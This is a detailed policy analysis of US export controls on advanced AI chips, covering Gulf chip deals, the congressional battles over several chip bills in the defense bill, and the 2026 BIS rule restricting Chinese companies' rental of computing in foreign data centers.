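The United States can also trade access to its chips for commitments. The UAE gave up AI ties with China in exchange for American chips, which is a much clearer result than a hoped-for shift of buyers away from Huawei. But this supports conditional sales more than unlimited ones, since Washington needs to have more to offer if it wants the UAE to keep its promise. The diffusion rule also offered countries more chips in return for assurances, though on much less generous terms.

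Exports have done less for the political side of OpenAI's case. They may spread American suppliers' technical and security standards, but there is little sign that they are spreading democratic ones. In the July rule, BIS based the UAE's status on defense, investment and export enforcement. The rule set no conditions on how the Emirati government uses AI at home, and it let that government's agencies get chips without a license. Lehane had suggested barring the use of data centers to support human rights violators.

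The Middle East Institute described the contest with China as a "compute marathon" and argued that the United States must add capacity overseas to stay ahead. This argument does not depend on what China can export, and it is plausible if American companies use that capacity. Of Humain's planned 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

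### Diversion, leverage and computing abroad

Before the 2025 deals, American officials were already worried that China could get chips through the Middle East. Amid this concern, the Biden administration created a way in 2024 for trusted foreign data centers to receive chips without a license for each shipment (Digital Watch's *US eases AI chip exports to Middle Eastern data centres*).

Supporters of the exports reply that chips would be hard to steal from a huge, well-known campus. American companies will run much of it, the servers are heavy, and BIS has an export control officer in the country. This is a good answer to concerns about the theft of whole racks, although the dummy servers in the Supermicro case show that counting machines is not enough. The argument does not address remote use of the chips by Chinese customers, which was one reason G42's licenses were contentious.

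License-free access also removes a check, because an official who reviews each application can ask about new customers or refuse the next shipment. A former Commerce official told Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that under the July rule there will "no longer" be room for that debate inside the administration. BIS can still remove a company from the list, but that is a much bigger step than delaying one license.

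Critics also fear that the exports give the Gulf states leverage over the United States. An American company with a large share of its computing in Abu Dhabi depends on the Emirati government for power, permits and protection, and may depend on Emirati money too. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services in November 2026, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Despite its caution about exports, Anthropic has also sought Gulf money.

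Washington has leverage in return, because data centers need new chips every few years as old ones wear out or become obsolete, and G42's approval expires in April 2027. But Senator Elizabeth Warren doubts that officials are willing to use that leverage. She pointed out that the Emirati royal behind both G42 and the investment firm MGX had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In the July rule, BIS promised to review license applications involving MGX favorably. MGX had also used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article. These investments give the president's family a financial interest in good relations with MGX's backers, though they don't prove that the investments led to the rule.

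Anthropic warned in 2025 that cheap energy would draw data centers abroad. In response, the administration points to the UAE's promise of matching investment. This is convincing if American construction lacks money or if the Gulf can supply power that American sites lack. Matching investment helps much less if chips are scarce, because chips installed in Abu Dhabi are unavailable to American data centers.

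The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, showed that data centers in the Gulf could come under military attack, a risk that had played little part in the debate. OpenAI's security proposals had concerned theft, espionage and diversion. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Stargate site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

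Six people told Reuters that Emirati officials are revising their plans for the campus, and four of the six said it would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country. Officials are also considering building underground or inside mountains and installing interceptors against drones and missiles. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Oracle, now a partner in Stargate UAE, had criticized the diffusion rule for barring approved companies from putting more than 7% of their computing in any one Tier 2 country. That limit would also have reduced how much computing a company could lose in a single war.

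## How have the companies fought over chip bills in Congress?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its licensing policy whenever the administration wants, as it did for the H20 and the H200, but if Congress writes a limit into law, the president needs another law to remove it. Nvidia and its opponents have therefore fought hard over a handful of chip bills, mostly by trying to get them into or out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Nvidia got its way in December 2025. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to add three measures that would restrict chip sales to China, track exported chips and limit sales of chipmaking machines.

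### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, promoted the GAIN AI Act in 2025 with the support of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting powerful AI chips while American companies were waiting for them. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, including the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832.

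To sell H200s to Alibaba, for example, Nvidia would have had to give American customers the chance to buy them first. It would then have had to certify to BIS that it had no backlog of American orders, that the sale would not delay American customers, and that Alibaba was not getting a better price or terms. BIS would have had to deny the license while American buyers were still waiting.

The effect on Nvidia would have depended on how BIS defined a backlog. In October 2025 Nvidia said it expected about $500 billion in revenue from its Blackwell chips and their successors through the end of 2026, most of it from orders it had not yet filled. A customer that orders chips in October for delivery in June may not want them any sooner. If BIS had treated every unfilled order as a backlog, Nvidia could have sold almost none of these chips to China during a boom. If BIS had counted only late deliveries,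 Nvidia might have been able to certify most sales without trouble. Officials would also have had to decide whether an American company waiting for a Blackwell chip should block the sale of an older H200.

The bill would have let American companies that met security and ownership requirements send chips to their own data centers abroad without applying for a license each time. A hyperscaler would have gained both this easier shipping and priority at home over Chinese buyers.

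The bill protected American buyers, so once they had all the chips they wanted, it would have done little to stop BIS from licensing the rest for China. A government worried about Chinese military AI would want to withhold chips from China even when they were plentiful.

### Who backed the bill and who opposed it

Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff it supported the bill too. Anthropic also backed it, while Google and Meta had not taken a position. The bill set Nvidia against Microsoft and Amazon, two of its largest customers. Amazon's caution is understandable, since the bill would restrict a supplier whose chips it still needed.

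Earlier that year, Microsoft had wanted to abolish the diffusion rule's caps, while Anthropic had wanted to keep them. The GAIN AI Act suited both companies because it put no cap on Microsoft's data centers in countries like Poland or the UAE and made chips harder for Chinese labs to buy.

Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill was meant to solve "a problem that does not exist". It also claimed that the bill would restrict competition worldwide in any industry that used mainstream computing chips. This was an exaggeration, because the certification concerned sales to arms-embargoed countries, although the bill's statement of policy referred more broadly to "foreign entities". Huang later called the bill "even more detrimental to the United States" than the diffusion rule.

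White House officials also urged lawmakers to reject the bill, Bloomberg reported in November 2025. The administration had a reason to oppose it regardless of what Nvidia said, because the bill would have taken a decision away from the president while he was using chip licenses in trade talks with China.

### Was any American buyer going short?

Nvidia's main factual claim was that its sales to China left no American customer without chips. In early September 2025, the company said it had more than enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay. It acknowledged that cloud companies had rented out all the H100s and H200s they had online, but said this did not prevent anyone from buying new ones.

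That distinction is fair. A start-up that cannot rent an H200 is short of computing power, but perhaps because its cloud provider has not bought enough chips or has nowhere to put them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that November that his company's biggest problem was a lack of power and finished buildings, and that it could end up with chips in storage that it couldn't plug in. Days earlier, Microsoft had told investors that it expected to be short of data center capacity until at least the middle of 2026, a shortage that more Nvidia chips would not have solved.

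The claim also held for the H20. Nvidia had already made those chips for the Chinese market, and few American buyers wanted a weakened product when they could buy an H200.

It is much weaker for new production. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell with closely related processes, and both chips need fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. All of these were scarce. At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have had to make about 1.3 million more, and had asked TSMC to increase production. Nvidia said that licensed sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers. That could be true only if its suppliers could expand fast enough to cover both, or if American buyers lacked the electricity to run more chips anyway.

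So Nvidia was probably right that few American companies were waiting for older chips in the fall of 2025, but that is little evidence of what would have happened if China had been allowed to buy millions of H200s. If Nvidia's claim was true in general, it could easily have signed the certifications the bill required. Its best reply is that "backlog" was a vague word to certify under penalty of law. A rival or an impatient customer could also have claimed to be waiting for chips in order to delay a sale.

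### How the bill fell out of the 2025 defense bill

The defense bill that the Senate passed 77 to 20 in October 2025 included the GAIN AI Act. The House version had no equivalent, so the final text depended on negotiations between leaders of the two chambers. An opponent could therefore block the provision without winning a vote, by persuading a few negotiators that it was not worth keeping.

Huang met privately with Republican senators on December 3. Reporters were already hearing that day that negotiators would leave the bill out, a decision Huang called wise. The meeting probably came too late to cause that decision, which is better explained by months of lobbying and the White House's opposition.

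President Trump signed the defense bill on December 18, 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress had passed one for the 65th year in a row.

At the December 2026 Senate hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Nvidia spent about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so the amount it spent on this bill must have been smaller.

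The bill's main idea survived in a weaker form when BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026 and attached conditions to protect American buyers. A few months earlier, Nvidia had called similar protections a solution to a nonexistent problem. Unlike the bill, however, the January rule came with permission to sell, and BIS could loosen the conditions later without asking Congress.

### The SAFE Chips Act

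Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on December 4, 2025, the day after Huang's visit. The bill would have kept the existing limits in place for 30 months. During that time, the Commerce Department would have had to deny any license to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea a chip more powerful than those it already allowed. After that, the department could have changed the limits, but it would have had to brief Congress a month beforehand.

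When the senators introduced their bill, the strongest Nvidia chip that the government allowed in China was the H20, which is far weaker than the H200. Trump announced the H200 sales four days later, so the bill would then have overturned his decision instead of preserving his policy. This made the bill much harder for Republicans to support.

The SAFE Chips Act was simpler than the GAIN AI Act. BIS would not have had to investigate who was waiting for chips, and it could not have approved an H200 sale even during a glut. But as chips improve, a fixed ceiling at the level of the H20 falls further behind what Chinese companies can make themselves, and at some point it costs American companies sales without denying China much. The 30-month term was a way to force a review before the limit was badly out of date.

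### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, from May 2025, deals with chips after they leave the country. As drafted, it would let officials track them through data center inspections, written statements from the companies that hold them, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

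These options differ greatly in strength. A smuggler can sign a false statement, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case described how dummy servers can deceive inspectors. A signal from the chip is much harder to fake. If the bill becomes law, its effect will depend on which option the Commerce Department chooses, and companies will have another chance to lobby when the department chooses.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

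Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but his account fits the location software that Nvidia has since developed. It weakens the association's argument more than Nvidia's, because the association had told Congress that the technology might not work. Nvidia had publicly objected that such controls were unsafe, a view it could hold while admitting that it knew how to build them.

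Nvidia has since moved closer to what the bill would require. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Huang testified in the Senate three days later, and Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, noted the timing. The company may have hoped to show that no law was needed, but the announcement also showed lawmakers that mandatory tracking was practical, at least for one class of customer.

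### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act after Trump announced the H200 sales. Its main provision would extend the review process for large arms sales abroad to advanced AI chips going to China and other adversaries. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving a chip sale, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a resolution against it.

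His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, even though David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had attacked it. Sacks endorsed a social media post that called the bill the work of Trump's enemies and former Obama and Biden staff, and that singled out Amodei of Anthropic. That description is hard to accept, since nearly every Republican on the committee supported their chairman's bill.

A 30-day review gives Congress limited power to stop a sale, because the president can veto a resolution that blocks it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Trump vetoed all of them.

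The review would still make licenses public sooner, or at least known to lawmakers. Earlier notice would have mattered for the H200 licenses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, Mast released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not yet shipped any of the chips by May, so Congress would have had time to object if it had known about the approvals then.

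### The contest over the 2026 defense bill

Supporters of the controls began earlier in 2026 than in 2025. Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's text of the fiscal 2027 defense bill by mid-July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The House passed its own version of the defense bill on July 22. One chip measure in that version would instead stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese chips made on silicon carbide, a material used mostly in power electronics, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

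By late September, Nvidia and AMD had turned to the administration again and were pressing it to remove or soften the China chip provisions, including the AI OVERWATCH Act (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). AMD had kept out of most of the public argument, but it had as much reason as Nvidia to oppose a law that would let Congress delay its sales. Warren warned that the companies' profits might override national security. In a Senate Banking Committee statement that summer, she had asked whether Huang was lobbying senators to kill the bipartisan bills.

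White House officials were negotiating over the bills by late October. They gave congressional staff feedback on the export control measures, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. Officials can use feedback to weaken a bill, but it also suggests that these officials thought some version might pass.

On October 29, The New York Times reported Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed. Within two weeks, lawmakers and advocates said Congress had become more likely to restrict China's access to chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican and Trump ally, spoke of a growing consensus on November 12, the day Huang resigned (CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)).

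This support predated the scandal. The AI OVERWATCH Act had been in the Senate's text since July, and Mast's committee had approved it almost unanimously in January. But the scandal weakened the opposition, because Nvidia had relied heavily on Huang's personal standing with Trump and Republican senators, and a senator who had taken his advice in 2025 now had to explain why. Reports about the H200 licenses and the Megaspeed investigation came out in the same weeks, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to Huang's conduct alone.

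His return did not restore Nvidia's position in Congress. Mollman and Feldman reported that Trump called him twice during his 11 days out of the job, but Republican senators were among Huang's harshest questioners on December 3. According to Hendrix, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

Senators had also begun to use their power over appointments. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's apparent reluctance to testify had led to "two more holds for Commerce positions", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. A hold is a senator's objection that delays a nominee's confirmation. The committee then authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear on December 17.

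### What congressional leaders agreed to

Scott's support mattered because his committee handles export controls in the Senate. On December 3 he first signaled his support for the chip measures, according to Politico reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The full text of the defense bill was expected within days.

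The third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict advanced chipmaking equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Anthropic had asked in May for tighter controls on such equipment. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that it get American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so it has more current business at stake in the package than Nvidia does.

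| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | put American buyers ahead of buyers in arms-embargoed countries | left out of the defense bill in 2025 |
| SAFE Chips Act | freeze the chip limits of late 2025 for 30 months | not among the three measures agreed |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other advanced chip licenses | agreed for the defense bill |
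| Chip Security Act | require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips | agreed for the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | restrict chipmaking equipment and its servicing | agreed for the defense bill |

The agreed version of the AI OVERWATCH Act also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers, a provision backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. Its ban on Blackwell-class chips is much looser than the SAFE Chips Act would have been. A GB200 processor has about two and a half times the total processing performance of an H200, and the government could still license the H200 unless Congress blocked the sale. The definition of a Blackwell-class chip will also matter because Nvidia has often designed products to fall just below a legal limit.

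The ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because Trump had already excluded Blackwell from the sales he approved in 2025 and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. But for 18 months, the law would prevent Trump from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing as part of a trade deal, even if Huang persuaded him to.

Huang did not openly fight the bills at the hearing. Banks recalled Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act and asked him, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Faisal reports that Huang said he did not recall the comment. Huang could easily concede in his written statement that America should get the best chips first, because the GAIN AI Act was by then no longer among the bills Congress was about to add. Warren, who backs all three agreed measures, summarized them as no chips for China, no chipmaking equipment for China, and a tag on every chip that leaves the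 United States.

### Whether Trump will sign

The president's view is less clear. His officials opposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and Sacks attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, but in November 2026 the administration tightened its own rules on remote access.

Darrell West, a technology policy specialist at the Brookings Institution think tank, thinks Trump will have to accept almost anything in the defense bill because he wants higher military spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65%. Both spoke to Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published on the day of the hearing, so Steinhauser may not have known of Scott's decision. Steinhauser expected a bargain in which Trump gets Huang back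 at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chips, but there is no public evidence of such a deal.

Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020 over provisions that had little to do with military spending, and Congress overrode him within ten days. He could more easily ask Republican negotiators to remove a measure before the final text comes out, as happened with the GAIN AI Act. That would gain Nvidia less time than it did in 2025, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and could bring the same bills back within weeks.

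## Can Chinese companies rent chips they cannot buy, and what do cloud providers want?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually rent one in another country. On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license for data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. American cloud companies may lose some Chinese customers under the rule, but it also lets them get chips in Southeast Asia more easily than their local competitors can.

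### Why renting was legal

American export law covers commodities, software and technology, but not services. When a developer in Hangzhou rents servers in Malaysia, it sends in data and code and gets back a trained model. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the data center sells the developer a service.

BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS similarly reasoned that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export, provided the user could not download the software or receive its code.

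The law therefore treated owning chips and renting them differently. ByteDance needed a license to install its own H200s in Malaysia, under a requirement dating from November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian company could install the same chips there and rent them to ByteDance without a license. The May 2026 guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

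### How much Chinese companies rented

The Wall Street Journal has described several large rentals. The last column assumes eight H100s per server and 40,000 TPP for each Blackwell processor.

| Reported | Place and customer | Chips | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Brisbane, for a company in Beijing | more than 300 servers with H100s | 38 million |
| June 2025 | Malaysia, for a Chinese AI developer | about 300 servers with Nvidia chips | 38 million, if they were H100s |
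| November 2025 | Jakarta, for INF Tech of Shanghai | about 2,300 Blackwell processors | 92 million |
| March 2026 | Malaysia, for ByteDance | about 36,000 Blackwell processors, planned | 1.4 billion |

In the June 2025 case, the developer's engineers flew to Malaysia with the training data on hard drives in their suitcases. In Jakarta, an Indonesian telecommunications company bought the machines that INF Tech was to use. ByteDance's planned cluster alone had almost twice the computing power that the AI diffusion rule would have let a Tier 2 country import under license over three years.

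Nvidia responded to the ByteDance report by saying, accurately, that the export rules, by design, allowed companies to build and run clouds outside the controlled countries. That position also fits Nvidia's commercial interest, since the company sells a chip whether the final user owns or rents it.

Some Chinese institutions rented from American companies instead. Reuters reviewed tender documents in August 2024 and found that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account to use A100 and H100 chips. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws. Even at $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. The Southeast Asian clusters matter much more than accounts like this one.

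### Proposals to identify customers or control access

The first serious attempt to address renting came in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have let the government learn when a Chinese lab was renting chips, but it would not have banned the rental.

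Not all cloud companies and trade groups objected to the idea. Microsoft had suggested something similar in 2023, which it called KY3C (know your cloud, customers and content). But NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, warned that the reporting requirement could deter international collaboration.

Checking large customers should not be very hard, because a company that rents thousands of chips normally negotiates a contract. The cost would come mostly from the many small accounts that people open online. American providers' complaint about competition was stronger, because the proposal covered them and the foreign resellers of their services but not an independent Malaysian company with the same Nvidia chips. A Chinese lab could have avoided the checks by renting from that company instead.

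The department did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order behind its AI reporting requirement on his first day.

Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying law to let BIS control access to a chip over a network the same way it controls the chip's export. Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by Introl, a data center services company.

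Under Lawler's bill, BIS would still have to write rules before any rentals were banned, which would give cloud companies a second chance to argue over thresholds and exemptions. The bill's main advantage is legal certainty, because BIS would no longer need to connect a rental to the movement of a chip.

### Why the rule came out when it did

BIS issued its own rule before the Senate acted. Around November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the work was nearly done and that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Four days later BIS released the 132-page text, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Officials are unlikely to have written all of it in the 18 days after The New York Times reported Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed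 executive, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea for it.

The release came on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The timing was surprising because his administration had earlier treated chip controls as something to trade with Beijing. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which led a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations to remark, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

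Chinese companies had expected the change. Reuters reported on November 12 that some were contacting foreign data centers to reserve Nvidia capacity, and that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people. Signing contracts early would have gained these companies little, because the rule also covers existing rentals.

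### How the rule works

The BIS rule still regulates the chip, but it makes the license depend on who would use it. This is less direct than treating remote access as an export, which is how the rule is often described, for example in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will give a "significant" volume of computing to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. The rule applies wherever the data center is, and a subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial.

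A Malaysian data center that buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to Alibaba may need a license, even though the chips have not moved. The export regulations count a change in how the buyer uses an item as a transfer within a country. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even to an operator that took no part in the original export. Putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid it either.

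A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can therefore provide up to 757 H100s or 300 GB200 processors (a little over four racks of 72) without a license. Every cluster in the table of rentals would exceed the limit, and the one in Brisbane would be about three times over it.

A cluster of 757 H100s is far too small to train a leading model. Even at full theoretical speed, it would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run at which the diffusion rule began to control a model's weights. But it could repeat DeepSeek's training of V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in about five months. With one small rented cluster, a Chinese lab under this limit could not train a model that would be competitive in late 2026, but it could still train one like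 the model that unsettled American investors in January 2025.

A customer cannot get around the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of several linked data centers, because BIS counts their combined computing power. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The limit restricts training more than inference, or running finished models, because separate sites can answer different users without exchanging much data.

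It also matters whether BIS applies the limit to each customer or to all of them together. Its introduction refers to computing for "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed countries, while Morrison Foerster describes the total provided to "companies" there. Under a per-customer limit, a data center could provide 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms, which would put it almost ten times over a combined limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise the counting method in their comments.

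### Existing customers and new shipments

Data centers that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies need a license by February 17, 2027, to continue. BIS warns that those without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that needs new Nvidia chips every few years, but weaker for one that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out. The wording suggests that BIS is less certain of its power over rentals that began before the rule, which is one reason Lawler's bill could still matter.

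The rule also makes claims about the legal status of past data centers that served Chinese customers remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has good reason to dispute any suggestion that it broke the law.

A separate license requirement applies to chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Qualifying shipments already on their way on November 19 do not need a new license if they arrive by December 21.

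Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this license as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without applying, while a Malaysian company would have to apply. The exclusion does not let Microsoft rent more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba from that site, because the rule on remote access also covers American companies' foreign data centers.

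The same document makes it harder to order advanced chips from a foreign factory. Manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data center chip. The document removes some of the ways designers can overcome that presumption if they are in countries that need a license for AI chips. Without this change, a Chinese company might have set up a design firm in Singapore and had its own processors made instead of renting Nvidia's.

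BIS removed most of the diffusion rule from the regulations, including its worldwide license requirement and its control on model weights. That ended what Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had called a "regulatory purgatory". Most countries now face neither a cap nor a general license requirement for AI chips.

### What Chinese companies can still rent

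The largest remaining gap is in the United States. The rule covers exports to data centers abroad, so it does not apply to a chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Virginia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The 2024 proposal would have helped the government see some of this use, since it covered American cloud providers at home.

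The US government may have more control over a domestic data center than over one in Malaysia, because American investigators can get a court order for its records and shut it down in an emergency. But a Chinese lab renting the chips still gets its trained model either way. If the purpose of the controls is to deny Chinese developers computing power, as BIS says, the chips' location makes little difference.

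BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses videos for social media users or products for online shoppers. It considers them less of a security threat than systems that train advanced models. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos, but chips used to rank videos can also train language models. A data center will have to rely on the customer's word, contract terms or its own monitoring to know how the chips are being used.

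Identifying the customer is also difficult. A Chinese lab could rent through a Singaporean shell company, or through a reseller that divides a large cluster among several accounts. BIS requires data centers to investigate direct and indirect ownership, so foreign operators now have to do much of what the 2024 proposal would have required of American ones. Honest operators will probably turn away some legitimate customers whose owners they cannot identify, while less careful operators may want the business.

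### Who gains and who loses

Nvidia began restricting these rentals before the government did. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the company reportedly told foreign cloud providers in early November to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and quotes the reaction "It will definitely hurt business". Under Nvidia's limit, if revenue is proportional to chips, a provider with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times what BIS now allows without a license.

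After the rule came out, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues attribute this report to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz. They also cite reports that Dell and Supermicro have warned buyers in the region not to expect the servers they ordered, that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects.

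SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. That is about five times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The two figures measure different things, and some delayed projects may go ahead once they have licenses or new customers. Even so, the figures suggest renting had become a much bigger business than the direct sales Nvidia spent 2025 lobbying for.

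The losses fall mainly on independent operators in Southeast Asia. They need licenses for new chips, their Chinese customers may have to leave, and their lenders are nervous. American hyperscalers can keep building in the same countries and may be able to buy unfinished data centers cheaply. Oracle may have the most to lose among the American companies, because SemiAnalysis reported in early 2025 that ByteDance was a large customer of its data centers in Malaysia. The exemption for recommender systems could preserve some of that business.

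So American cloud companies have reason to like the rule's exclusion for US-headquartered buyers, and to want a higher threshold or a count that treats each Chinese customer separately. An operator can also apply for a license for a particular customer, which gives companies another reason to lobby the officials who review applications.

Chinese labs may respond by training models at home and running them on rented chips abroad, according to SemiAnalysis. That would fit within the rule's limits on linked data centers, but it would increase demand for training chips in China, where Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200. Huawei would gain customers if its chips were good enough for training and it could make enough of them.

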